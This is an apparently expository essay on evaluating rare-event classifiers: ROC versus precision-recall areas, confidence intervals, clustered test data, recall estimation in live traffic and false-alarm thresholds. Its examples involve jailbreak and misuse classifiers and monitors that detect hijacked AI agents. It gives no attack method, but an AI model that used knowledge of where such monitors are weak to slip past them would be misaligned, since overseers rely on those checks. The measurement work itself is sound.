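The standard advice for years has been to use precision-recall curves when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They simulated two classifiers much like A and B, both with a ROC AUC of 0.8, and the one with more positives at the top of its ranking had the higher PR AUC. They also examined one point on the weaker classifier's ROC curve. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the classifier had 500 true positives and 160 false positives at that point. Increasing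 the negatives to 10,000 raised the false positives to 1,600, so precision fell from about 75% to 25% even though the ROC curve looked the same.

Their evidence from real data came from five programs that look for genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the best ROC AUC, 0.886, but a PR AUC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had the best PR AUC, 0.106, and a ROC AUC of 0.772. The choice of program would therefore have depended on the measure. The ROC AUCs gave a biologist little reason to hesitate before using either program, but even the better PR AUC was low enough to give one.

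Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, accept the simulation results but disagree with the conclusion. They drew scores for three simulated classifiers at ratios of one positive to 1, 9 and 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. ROC AUC stayed constant for each classifier, while PR AUC changed drastically. They argue that ROC AUC should stay constant because only the dataset has changed, not the quality of the classifier. They also tried subtracting the random baseline from PR AUC, dividing by the baseline, and rescaling, but none of these removed the effect of prevalence, because that effect depends on the shape of the curve. For example, when prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, classifier A loses about a third of its PR AUC and classifier B loses nearly all of it.

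Some studies had nevertheless found that ROC AUC rises as positives become rarer. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision-recall curve as a performance metric for rare binary events*, tested models that predict where a species lives. Extending the map far beyond the species' range affected ROC AUC but not PR AUC. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to easy negatives, like those in the last row of the table of ten prompts. They reproduced the effect with a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to the antibody's target. ROC AUC did not change when they drew more negatives at random, but it rose when they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative.

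This explanation is convincing, but it supports ROC AUC less strongly than the paper's title suggests. People often build large imbalanced test sets by adding whatever negatives are easiest to collect, and those tend to be easy to classify. For example, adding thousands of recipe requests to the test set for a chemical weapons classifier will raise its ROC AUC without making it any better at separating dangerous chemistry from coursework.

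Medical statisticians mostly prefer ROC AUC to PR AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see "no grounds to call [ROC AUC] misleading". They object that PR AUC has no clear interpretation and leaves out true negatives, which in medicine are healthy patients spared an unnecessary operation. But they say that no value of ROC AUC is high enough to prove a model useful, whether or not the classes are balanced. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends ROC AUC as one of four essential items, along with a measure of clinical usefulness.

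Some recent papers still repeat the older advice. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls ROC AUC potentially deceptive under severe class imbalance, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same view.

### How each area weights mistakes

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two areas into a common form. Let t run over the scores of the positive cases, and let F(t) be the share of all cases that the classifier flags at threshold t. With π for prevalence:

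ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

PR AUC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

In the list of ten prompts, the false positive rates at the four positives are 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. They average 0.21, and subtracting this from 1 gives the ROC AUC of 0.79. For PR AUC, each rate is first divided by the share of prompts flagged at that point. These shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and the resulting ratios average 0.42. Multiplying that average by 0.6, the share of prompts that are negative, and subtracting the product from 1 gives 0.75, as before.

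Apart from a fixed factor for prevalence, the two areas differ only in that PR AUC divides by F(t), the share of cases flagged at threshold t. ROC AUC gives all false positives the same weight. In PR AUC, a false positive that appears when the classifier flags 1 case in 1,000 weighs 100 times as much as one that appears when it flags 1 in 10.

Their second theorem is that correcting a single mistake, meaning a positive ranked directly below a negative, always raises PR AUC more when the mistake is higher in the ranking. The ten prompts contain two such mistakes, at ranks 2 and 3 and at ranks 6 and 7. Swapping either pair raises ROC AUC by 1/24. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.75 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.77.

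The theorem has some exceptions for average precision on a finite list. If a ranking starts with four negatives, followed by three positives, a negative and a positive, correcting the lower mistake helps slightly more than correcting the higher one. The gain is proportional to the precision at the positive being moved up, divided by the number of flags above it. The theorem therefore holds whenever precision falls or stays level down the list, as it usually does when a working classifier produces the ranking.

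McDermott and colleagues conclude that rarity alone is no reason to prefer PR AUC. They recommend ROC AUC when nobody knows how the classifier will be used, because there is then no reason to treat one mistake as worse than another. They also recommend it when missing a positive does great harm, as in cancer screening, since the operator will set a low threshold and mistakes among the highest-scored cases won't matter. PR AUC suits a search for promising drug molecules, where only the few with the highest scores will undergo expensive tests.

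This scheme is hard to apply to safety classifiers. A missed attack can do serious harm, which favors ROC AUC. But an operator with a million conversations and 1,000 positives can't use a low threshold, because reviewers would have to read hundreds of thousands of harmless conversations. Only the top of the ranking is usable, so PR AUC's weighting is more suitable when people review the flags, as long as the prevalence in the calculation is realistic. ROC AUC is easier to defend for a first filter that takes little compute and passes its flags to a second classifier.

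### Groups with different prevalence

PR AUC gives extra weight to mistakes among high scores. When groups in the data have different shares of positives, the group with the larger share tends to have higher scores, so more of its mistakes get that extra weight. McDermott and colleagues' third theorem assumes that scores in the group with the smaller share are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 20% of its cases with a score of 0.2 are positive. The theorem then implies that as positives in that group become vanishingly rare, the correction that raises PR AUC most will almost certainly involve only cases from the other group.

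They tested this with two simulated groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. At each of 25 steps, a program shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the version with the highest score. When the score was ROC AUC, the ranking improved in both groups. When the score was PR AUC, the ranking improved in the 5% group but got worse in the 1% group.

The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets, split by sex and by race, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Selecting models by PR AUC favoured the higher-prevalence group more clearly as the difference in prevalence grew, although no difference was as large as in the simulation. Perfect calibration is also a strong assumption. Still, a company that chose a misuse classifier by PR AUC alone could get one that works well in languages where misuse is common and poorly in languages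 where it is rare, so it should check each language separately.

### What the two sides agree on

The two papers disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier also report that ROC curves don't change with prevalence, and they describe a one-to-one correspondence between the points on the two curves. Anyone who knows the prevalence can convert one curve into the other with the precision formula. Richardson and colleagues call the precision-recall curve highly informative for comparing classifiers on the same dataset. Both papers warn against comparing ROC AUCs when the curves cross, and both recommend examining the part of the curve with few false positives.

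Much of the argument comes from confusing the curves with the areas under them. Richardson and colleagues trace the standard advice to a 2006 paper in which Davis and Goadrich say that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class is rare. McDermott and colleagues point out that this paper never says to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC). They found 424 publications that claim PR AUC is better for rare classes; 167 cite nothing for the claim, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

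### Measures for the region with few false positives

The simplest alternative to an area is the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. The evaluator finds the threshold at which the classifier flags, for example, 1% of negatives, and reports the share of positives above it. At that threshold, the true positive rate is 60.4% for classifier A and 2.5% for classifier B. This metric doesn't depend on prevalence and is easy to explain, but it is uncommon. Of the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only the one for Meta's LlamaFirewall reported the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

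Using a false positive rate of 1% is mostly convention. In the running example it means 9,990 false flags, so an operator who can handle only 1,000 should look at 0.1%. Measuring lower rates takes more negatives in the test set. With six negatives, for example, the lowest rate above zero is one in six, or 17%.

Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing it by that rate gives the average true positive rate over the range, so one unlucky point matters less. Up to a false positive rate of 10%, A's true positive rate rises from 60% to 64% and averages 62%, while B's averages 12.5%. Many programs, including scikit-learn, report a rescaled version in which random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With m as the highest false positive rate included:

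scaled partial AUC = ½ × [1 + (partial AUC − m²/2) / (m − m²/2)]

This gives 0.80 for A and 0.54 for B. Papers need to state which version they use, because the same result here could be reported as either 0.62 or 0.80.

In Richardson and colleagues' antibody example, a modern program beat a crude baseline by 0.02 on full ROC AUC (0.89 to 0.87), but by 0.07 on the scaled partial AUC up to a 10% false positive rate. They used the 10% limit because it is customary in their field. It would be far too loose for the chat service, where it would allow 99,900 false flags.

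Van Calster and colleagues object to any use of partial AUC because the tolerable false positive rate depends on prevalence and on how many positives the classifier catches at that rate. This is a good argument in a clinic, where doctors can weigh the harm of a missed tumour against that of an unnecessary operation. It is weaker when reviewers can read only a limited number of flags a day. Nearly all flags are false when positives are rare, so that limit roughly fixes the false positive rate.

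An equivalent approach for precision and recall is to cap the share of flags that may be false and look for the highest recall within that cap, as *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) does. This suits an operator who has promised that, for example, at least half of all alerts will be real.

### Average precision at a stated prevalence

Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, keep average precision but recalculate it for a prevalence of the evaluator's choice. If the test set has prevalence π and the evaluator is interested in prevalence π₀, each false flag counts as

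c = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

false flags, and the adjusted precision is

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + c × FP)

Average precision at π₀ is the usual sum, computed with the adjusted precisions. For the ten prompts, lowering prevalence from 40% to 1% gives c = 66. The precisions at the four positives become 1.00, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02, and average precision falls from 0.75 to 0.27. Almost all of the 0.27 comes from the positive ranked first. If a single negative had outscored it, average precision would have been below 0.03. The formula corrects for prevalence but doesn't make up for the shortage of negatives in a small test set.

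Siblini and colleagues compared the formula with an older method that repeatedly removes random cases until the test set has the desired prevalence. On a set of card payments with 0.17% fraud, the two gave nearly the same results, and the formula needed no repeated sampling. They suggest using the lowest prevalence the operator expects, to see the worst case before deployment. Like the precision formula, this formula assumes that the scores within each class stay as they were in the test.

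Abbasi and colleagues used this measure on their detectors of hijacked agents:

| Detector | ROC AUC | Average precision at 10% attacks | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.403 | 0.152 | 0.098 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.523 | 0.232 | 0.156 |
| Sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.699 | 0.382 | 0.265 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.338 | 0.089 | 0.048 |
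| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

AlignmentCheck has a higher ROC AUC than the simple behavioural detector but a lower average precision at every attack rate shown. It separates hijacked sessions from normal ones fairly well overall, but has more false positives near the top of its ranking than the behavioural detector does. The difference is like the one between A and B but milder, and it occurs in detectors that someone might use.

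Average precision is an average over all levels of recall, so it can differ from the precision an operator will get at a particular threshold. At a 2% attack rate, the detector with behaviour and tool counts has an average precision of 0.232, about three times its precision of 0.076 at the chosen threshold.

### Which measure for which question

A comparison of how well two classifiers rank cases should use the same data for both and a measure that matches the intended use. Full ROC AUC is reasonable if the use is unknown. If only a small share of cases can be flagged, partial AUC or average precision at the expected prevalence is better. The choice matters most when positives are rare. Siblini and colleagues compared how different measures ranked 30 models on each of several hundred datasets, most of them fairly balanced. Even the two measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation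 of 0.81. On the four datasets with under 1% positives, however, the measures often disagreed about which model was best. Adjusting average precision to a prevalence of 50% made it rank models much as ROC AUC does, so choosing 50% for convenience loses the emphasis on the top of the list.

An operator can't choose a threshold from the area under a curve. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave ROC AUC, PR AUC and partial AUC unchanged, although a threshold of 10% would then flag nobody. Baygin and colleagues used five common rules to choose thresholds for the same set of scores. ROC AUC was therefore the same for all five, but the true positive rate ranged from 78% to 95% and precision from 70% down to 35%. An operator needs the individual points on the curve and the threshold for each.

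Forecasting the reviewers' workload takes both rates at the chosen threshold, the prevalence and the volume of traffic. With N conversations, the number of flags is

flags = N × [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

At a false positive rate of 1%, classifier A would send reviewers 10,594 of the million conversations and classifier B would send 10,015. The workload would be about the same, but reviewers would find 604 positives with A and 25 with B.

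## How many cases a measurement needs

The workload forecast treats the classifier's recall and false positive rate as known, but an evaluator can only estimate them from a test set. Recall is estimated from the positive cases alone and the false positive rate from the negatives alone, so the number of cases in each group limits how good its estimate can be. A test set with 20 positives and a million negatives gives an excellent estimate of the false positive rate but a poor estimate of recall.

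Suppose a classifier flags 18 of 20 positives. Its measured recall is 90%, but a classifier with a true recall of 70% would flag at least 18 of 20 about 3.5% of the time. The result doesn't firmly rule out a true recall of 70%.

### Intervals for a rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The method's coverage is the share of tests in which the range actually contains the true rate.

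The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the true recall at which the chance of finding 18 or more of 20 would be 2.5%, and its upper limit is the recall at which the chance of finding 18 or fewer would be 2.5%. These limits are 68% and 99%. With k positives found out of n, software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% point of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the upper limit as the 97.5% point of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. Coverage is at least 95% and often higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

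Most textbooks start with the normal approximation, or Wald interval. With p for the measured rate, it is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

This has two faults when the rate is near 0% or 100%. It is symmetric, although a classifier with a measured recall of 90% can have a true recall much further below 90% than above it. It also estimates the spread from the measured rate, so the estimated spread shrinks to zero as that rate approaches 100%.

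The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the spread at each candidate for the true rate. It contains every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured one. At a true recall of 70%, 1.96 standard errors is 20 percentage points, so 70% is just compatible with a measured 90%. At 97% it is only 7 points. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

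[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

| Method | 18 of 20 found | 20 of 20 found |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Exact | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% |

The normal approximation gives an interval with an upper limit of 103% recall in one column and an interval of zero width in the other. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both errors on a real benchmark in which language models had to complete 20 tasks with software tools. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They also simulated 80,000 small evaluations. Even with 100 cases, the nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time.

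The shortfall is far worse when a good classifier is tested on few positives. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated a true recall of 0.95 and found that the normal approximation had a coverage of 66% with 20 positives and 40% with 10. The main reason is that such a classifier finds all 20 positives in 36% of tests, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true recall.

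The bootstrap does no better here. It draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, recalculates the metric, and repeats this thousands of times, then takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the classifier found every positive in the test set, it will also find every positive in each new sample, so the interval again has no width. In Anglin's simulation, the bootstrap interval's coverage with 20 positives was also 66%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared many methods on evaluations with fewer than 100 cases, found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow, and recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no data. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

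Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for language-model evaluations in general, and it works well for the benchmarks with thousands of questions that Miller mostly discusses. Bowyer and colleagues agree about large benchmarks, but point out that the better methods take no extra effort and that evaluators who use them don't have to decide what counts as large. For recall on a rare label, the relevant sample size is the number of positives, which is seldom in the thousands.

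Anglin also calculated how many positives a measurement needs. The figures below are for a true recall of 90% and use the Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified Wilson interval that adds two hits and two misses to the data.

| Desired 95% interval | Positives needed |
|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 40 |
| ± 7.5 points | 69 |
| ± 5 points | 145 |
| ± 2.5 points | 562 |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many positives. Measuring a lower recall also takes more positives. For example, measuring a recall of 80% to within ±5 points takes 245.

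### When no negative is flagged

A classifier that flags none of its test negatives has a measured false positive rate of zero, but its true rate is unlikely to be zero. Testing on more negatives can rule out smaller true rates.

Suppose the true false positive rate is α. The chance that one negative escapes a flag is 1 − α, so the chance that m independent negatives all escape is (1 − α)^m. If this chance is at most δ, a rate of α or more would rarely produce such a clean result, and the evaluator can exclude it at confidence 1 − δ. Taking logarithms of (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − α) is negative, gives

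m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| False positive rate to exclude | Negatives needed with no flags |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a classifier flags none of m negatives, we can exclude false positive rates above about 3/m. The chat service in the running example needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for 50% precision, which takes about 3,300 negatives to demonstrate, and about 0.01% for 90% precision, which takes 30,000. These are minimums because they assume that no negatives are flagged. If one is flagged, excluding rates above 1% takes 473 negatives instead of 299.

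Abbasi and colleagues' text-reading detector flagged none of 825 negative sessions, so its measured precision was 100% at any attack rate. However, they report that its false positive rate could be as high as 0.4%, and that its precision is at least 77% at a 2% attack rate. At a 0.1% attack rate, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 15%.

The bound requires independent cases. Gao had only 23 independent negatives in one benchmark of web agents. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so the monitor's alarm rule had to abstain. Repeating each task many times would have added rows of data but no independent negatives.

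### Cases that come in clusters

Cases are independent if knowing the result for one doesn't help predict the result for another. Cases in a test set often aren't independent. If a classifier misses one prompt built from a jailbreak template, it will probably miss others built from the same template, so the tenth such prompt adds little information about how the classifier handles templates in general. Statisticians call any set of related cases a cluster, whether the cases share a template, share a user, or are near-copies of each other.

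The cost depends on cluster size and on how alike the results within a cluster are. Anglin uses the standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here B is the number of cases per cluster, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters. Cases are independent at ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 every case in a cluster has the same result, so each cluster counts as one case. The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. With 400 positives, a recall of 90% and ρ = 0.1, Anglin's interval is ± 4.3 points if there are 10 positives per cluster, but ± 9.3 points if there are 50. It is therefore better to collect positives from more sources than more from each source.

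Miller measured the effect on real evaluations of Anthropic's models. Adjusting for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. The gap can be larger when evaluators repeat the same trial. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, found that intervals that accounted for clustering were a median of 4.1 times as wide as ordinary Wilson intervals on the same data.

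### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap accounts for these similarities by resampling clusters in place of single cases:

1. Sort the test cases into clusters, and count the clusters.
2. Draw that many clusters at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Build a new sample from all the cases in each drawn cluster, including them again each time the cluster comes up.
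4. Calculate the metric on the new sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Suppose a test set has 100 positive prompts, ten from each of ten jailbreak templates. The classifier flags every prompt from nine templates and none from the tenth, so its recall is 90%. An ordinary bootstrap draws 100 prompts individually, so the number of missed prompts stays close to 10 and the interval for recall runs from 84% to 95%.

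Each resample in the cluster bootstrap draws ten templates with replacement. The template that the classifier misses is absent from 35% of resamples, which gives a recall of 100%. It appears once in 39% of resamples, twice in 19% and three times in 6%, which gives recalls of 90%, 80% and 70%. The interval for recall runs from 70% to 100%.

| Method | Unit | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
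| Ordinary bootstrap | 100 prompts | 84% to 95% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 10 templates | 70% to 100% |
| Wilson interval for 9 of 10 | 10 templates | 60% to 98% |

The last row counts each template as one case, which is fair here because all the cases from any one template had the same result. It shows that the cluster bootstrap's lower limit is still too optimistic. Ten clusters are very few, and the bootstrap only resamples templates in the test set, so it can't account for templates unlike them. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, notes that inference can also be unreliable when one or two clusters are very different from the rest, as the tenth template is.

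Anglin's simulations support the same conclusion. With fewer than 20 people and about 30 texts per person, the plain cluster bootstrap had coverage below 90%. An Agresti-Coull interval that treated all the texts as independent had coverage of only about 65%. Two methods brought coverage close to 95%. The first uses the effective sample size in a Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval, with a further correction for the small number of clusters. The second adds an artificial cluster with one hit and one miss, then uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the clusters and then the cases within each drawn cluster. When each person contributed only about three texts, the cluster bootstrap with the artificial cluster was sufficient, and the hierarchical version gave wider intervals than necessary.

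Sometimes the individual results are no longer available. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of unwanted behaviour in language models, had only the overall rate for some sets of 670 answers to 52 prompts. It therefore calculates the Wilson interval as if there were 52 cases, which is cautious but much safer than using 670.

Clustering affects negatives too. If 300 negatives are ten paraphrases each of 30 questions, and the classifier treats all the paraphrases of a question alike, finding no false positives rules out only false positive rates above about 10%, rather than 1%. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 2,686 usable agent runs, and resampled 117 clusters, one for each user task. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged only 3.8% of the benign runs, or about 15 of 392. Its precision at a 2% attack rate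 was 32%, with an interval from 20% to 59%, so it is unclear whether most of its alerts would be false.

### Enriched test sets and reweighting

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, collecting the 145 positives in Anglin's table by random sampling would mean labelling about 145,000 conversations. Evaluators therefore add extra positives to their test sets, then use the precision formula to reweight the results to the prevalence they expect.

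The older method discards positives, the scarcest data, until the test set has the right prevalence. To reach a 2% attack rate with the 825 negatives in Abbasi and colleagues' test set, an evaluator could keep only about 17 of the 831 hijacked sessions. An earlier version of their study discarded positives this way, and its interval for the detector with behaviour and tool counts was 2.46 times as wide as the interval from reweighting. If width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an evaluator who discards positives would need a test set about six times as large to match the narrower interval.

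Reweighting doesn't remove the need for negatives. Suppose the chat service's evaluator has 200 positives and 5,000 negatives, and the classifier flags 180 of the positives and 50 of the negatives. The estimated precision at 0.1% prevalence is 8.3%, as before. The next table shows how this estimate changes when one rate at a time is set to either end of its 95% Wilson interval.

| Rate | Estimate | 95% interval | Resulting range of precision |
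|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 7.8% to 8.6% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.76% to 1.32% | 6.4% to 10.6% |

Most of the uncertainty about precision comes from the negatives, even though they outnumber the positives 25 to 1. The relative error in a low false positive rate depends mainly on the number of flagged negatives, which is only 50 here. A better classifier would flag fewer negatives, so its test set would need even more of them.

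If the added positives come from professional testers who write unusually clever attacks, the interval may be narrow but still exclude the recall the operator will see. Adding more cases of the same kind won't correct that.

### Estimating recall in live traffic

The safest way to learn how a classifier performs on real traffic is to label some of it. Precision is easy to estimate because reviewers already read flagged conversations. A random sample of 1,000 flags would put the chat service's precision at 8.3%, give or take 1.7 points. Recall is much harder to estimate because it also depends on the positives the classifier missed. The chat service's classifier missed 100 positives among 989,110 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 of those conversations, on average, to find one.

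Stratified sampling makes the search more efficient. The evaluator divides the traffic into bands by score, labels a random sample from each, and takes a larger share of the bands where missed positives are likely. If band h has N_h conversations and reviewers find k_h positives among the n_h they label, then

estimated positives in band h = N_h × k_h / n_h

estimated recall = estimated positives in flagged bands / estimated positives in all bands

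With 10,000 labels to spend, the chat service might get these results:

| Band | Conversations | Labelled | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 1,000 | 83 | 904 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 4,000 | 18 | 90 |
| All lower scores | 969,110 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 904 / 994, or 91%. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten positives. If the classifier had flagged nine of them, the exact confidence interval for recall would run from 56% to nearly 100%.

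The recall estimate is weakest in the bottom band. By the zero-event bound, 5,000 labels without a positive rule out only rates above 0.06%, which is about 580 conversations in that band. If the band held 580 missed positives, recall would be 57%. A single positive among those labels would have added 194 to the estimated number of missed positives and lowered estimated recall to 76%. Showing that the band holds at most 100 missed positives would take about 29,000 labels without a positive. An evaluator who reports 91% is therefore partly trusting the classifier's lowest scores, even though a new kind of attack could easily get a low score.

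Sampling by score doesn't bias the estimated totals, even when the scores are bad. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes the method for online platforms under a European Union law, explains that this is because people still make the final decision about each sampled comment. A poor classifier only makes the estimate less precise. However, the estimates are only right on average over many samples, and a single one can still be too low if the sample happens to include no positives from the lowest-scoring band.

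Importance sampling replaces the bands with a separate probability for each conversation. If conversation i has probability qᵢ on each draw, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, then

estimated recall = (sum of yᵢ/qᵢ over flagged draws) / (sum of yᵢ/qᵢ over all draws)

Dividing by qᵢ corrects for the uneven sampling. A positive that was 50 times less likely than another to enter the sample counts 50 times as much. Every conversation needs some chance of selection, because the estimate leaves out any positives that could never be sampled.

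The gains vary in practice. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) reports that stratified sampling reduced the variance of accuracy estimates by over 65% in several cases. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines both methods by dividing cases into bands and sampling likely errors more often within each band. It measures overall error rates rather than recall, and the errors made up 0.44% to 19% of cases, so they were more common than the positives considered here.

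On images of handwritten digits with an error rate of 1%, 100 labels chosen by the combined method gave about one-ninth the mean squared error of 100 random labels. On a small set of breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to errors, while the combination did 1.65 times better. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone beat the combination. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro gave each band labels in proportion to its size, a sensible default for error rates. For the chat service's recall, however, this allocation would put only 2% of the labels in the band just below the threshold, where most of the missed positives are.

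A language model can label many more conversations than people can, but its mistakes bias the estimate. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which measures the model's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled, then corrects the estimate for that error. In simulations where the squared correlation between the model's scores and people's was 0.4, this was as useful as having about 1.5 times as many human labels. With a label as rare as 1 in 1,000, a small random sample would probably contain no positives to show the model's errors on them, so the human labels would also need to come from a sample weighted by score.

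## Setting a threshold for a small false-alarm budget

Operators often know how many false alarms they can tolerate before they know anything about the classifier. If the chat service's reviewers have time for 1,000 false flags, the budget is a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The best threshold is then the lowest one that stays within the budget.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the budget and define one false alarm, for example a flag on a message, a conversation or a user.
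2. Score a set of negatives that played no part in training, the calibration data, and find the lowest threshold that meets the budget on them.
3. Lock the threshold before anyone looks at the test data.
4. Apply it once to the test data, and report both the true and the false positive rate.

The false positive rate in step 4 can be above or below the budget, so measuring it is a check on the threshold. Picking the threshold on the test data removes that check and overstates the detection rate.

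Suppose a classifier gives random scores and the test set has 20 negatives. The evaluator lowers the threshold to the score of the second-highest negative, so that only one negative scores above it and the measured false positive rate is 5%. A new case, positive or negative, is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in a ranking with those negatives, so it has a 2 in 21 chance of scoring above the threshold. On average, the detection rate and the real false positive rate are therefore both 9.5%, but the evaluator would report a false positive rate of 5%, which makes the classifier look better than chance.

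If f of m negatives score above a threshold chosen this way, the real false positive rate averages (f + 1)/(m + 1). With 1,000 negatives, the average is 5.1% for a 5% budget, a trivial error, but 0.2% for a 0.1% budget, twice the reported rate. The relative error is therefore largest at the strict budgets that rare labels require.

Other choices made on test data have a similar effect. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. That version's test error was often much higher than the lowest of the 100, so choosing by test error would have made the probes look better than they are. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used test data to tune one setting, the weight for averaging two classifiers' scores. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair,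 so this probably did little harm.

### How much margin to leave

Calibration data are a sample, so a threshold that exactly meets the false-alarm budget on them will often produce too many false alarms in use. The table compares three rules for 100 calibration negatives and a 5% budget. The last column gives the chance that 100 negatives would produce no more than the permitted number of flags if the true false-alarm rate were 5%.

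| Rule | Calibration negatives that may score above the threshold | Average true false positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the budget exactly | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 95% confidence | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

Conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold for which (f + 1)/(m + 1) is at most the budget. This keeps the true false positive rate within the budget on average over possible calibration sets. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores, provided that the calibration negatives and the negatives in use come from the same distribution. A particular threshold can still exceed the budget, as the 44% in the table shows. The guarantee also doesn't cover detection, since a random scorer can satisfy it. An operator can use the same method to cap missed positives instead, but must then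 calibrate on positives, which are scarce.

The 95% rule protects against an unlucky calibration set, but it sets a higher threshold and needs more data. A 5% budget requires at least 19 negatives under conformal risk control and 59 under the 95% rule. For the chat service's 0.1% budget, the minimums are 999 and 2,995.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of rule on monitors that score a language model's output as the model writes it. False alarms stayed within budgets of 5% and more, both on mathematics solutions and on conversations with harmful content. Detection depended on the classifier. It was close to 100% on one set of harmful conversations, where the classifier had specific training for them, but below 80% on another, where the fallback was the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard. These experiments satisfied the method's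 main assumption by design, and a 5% budget is 50 times the chat service's.

### The unit of alarm

A monitor that checks an agent at every step can raise a false alarm at every step. If each check of a safe task has a false positive rate p, and the n checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor runs ten independent checks on each task, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, of safe tasks. Five checks give 22.6% and twenty give 64.2%. Checks on the same task are rarely independent, so the rate for ten checks could be anywhere from 5%, if all the false alarms fall on the same tasks, to 50%, if no task has more than one. An evaluator therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per check alone, even with a precise measurement.

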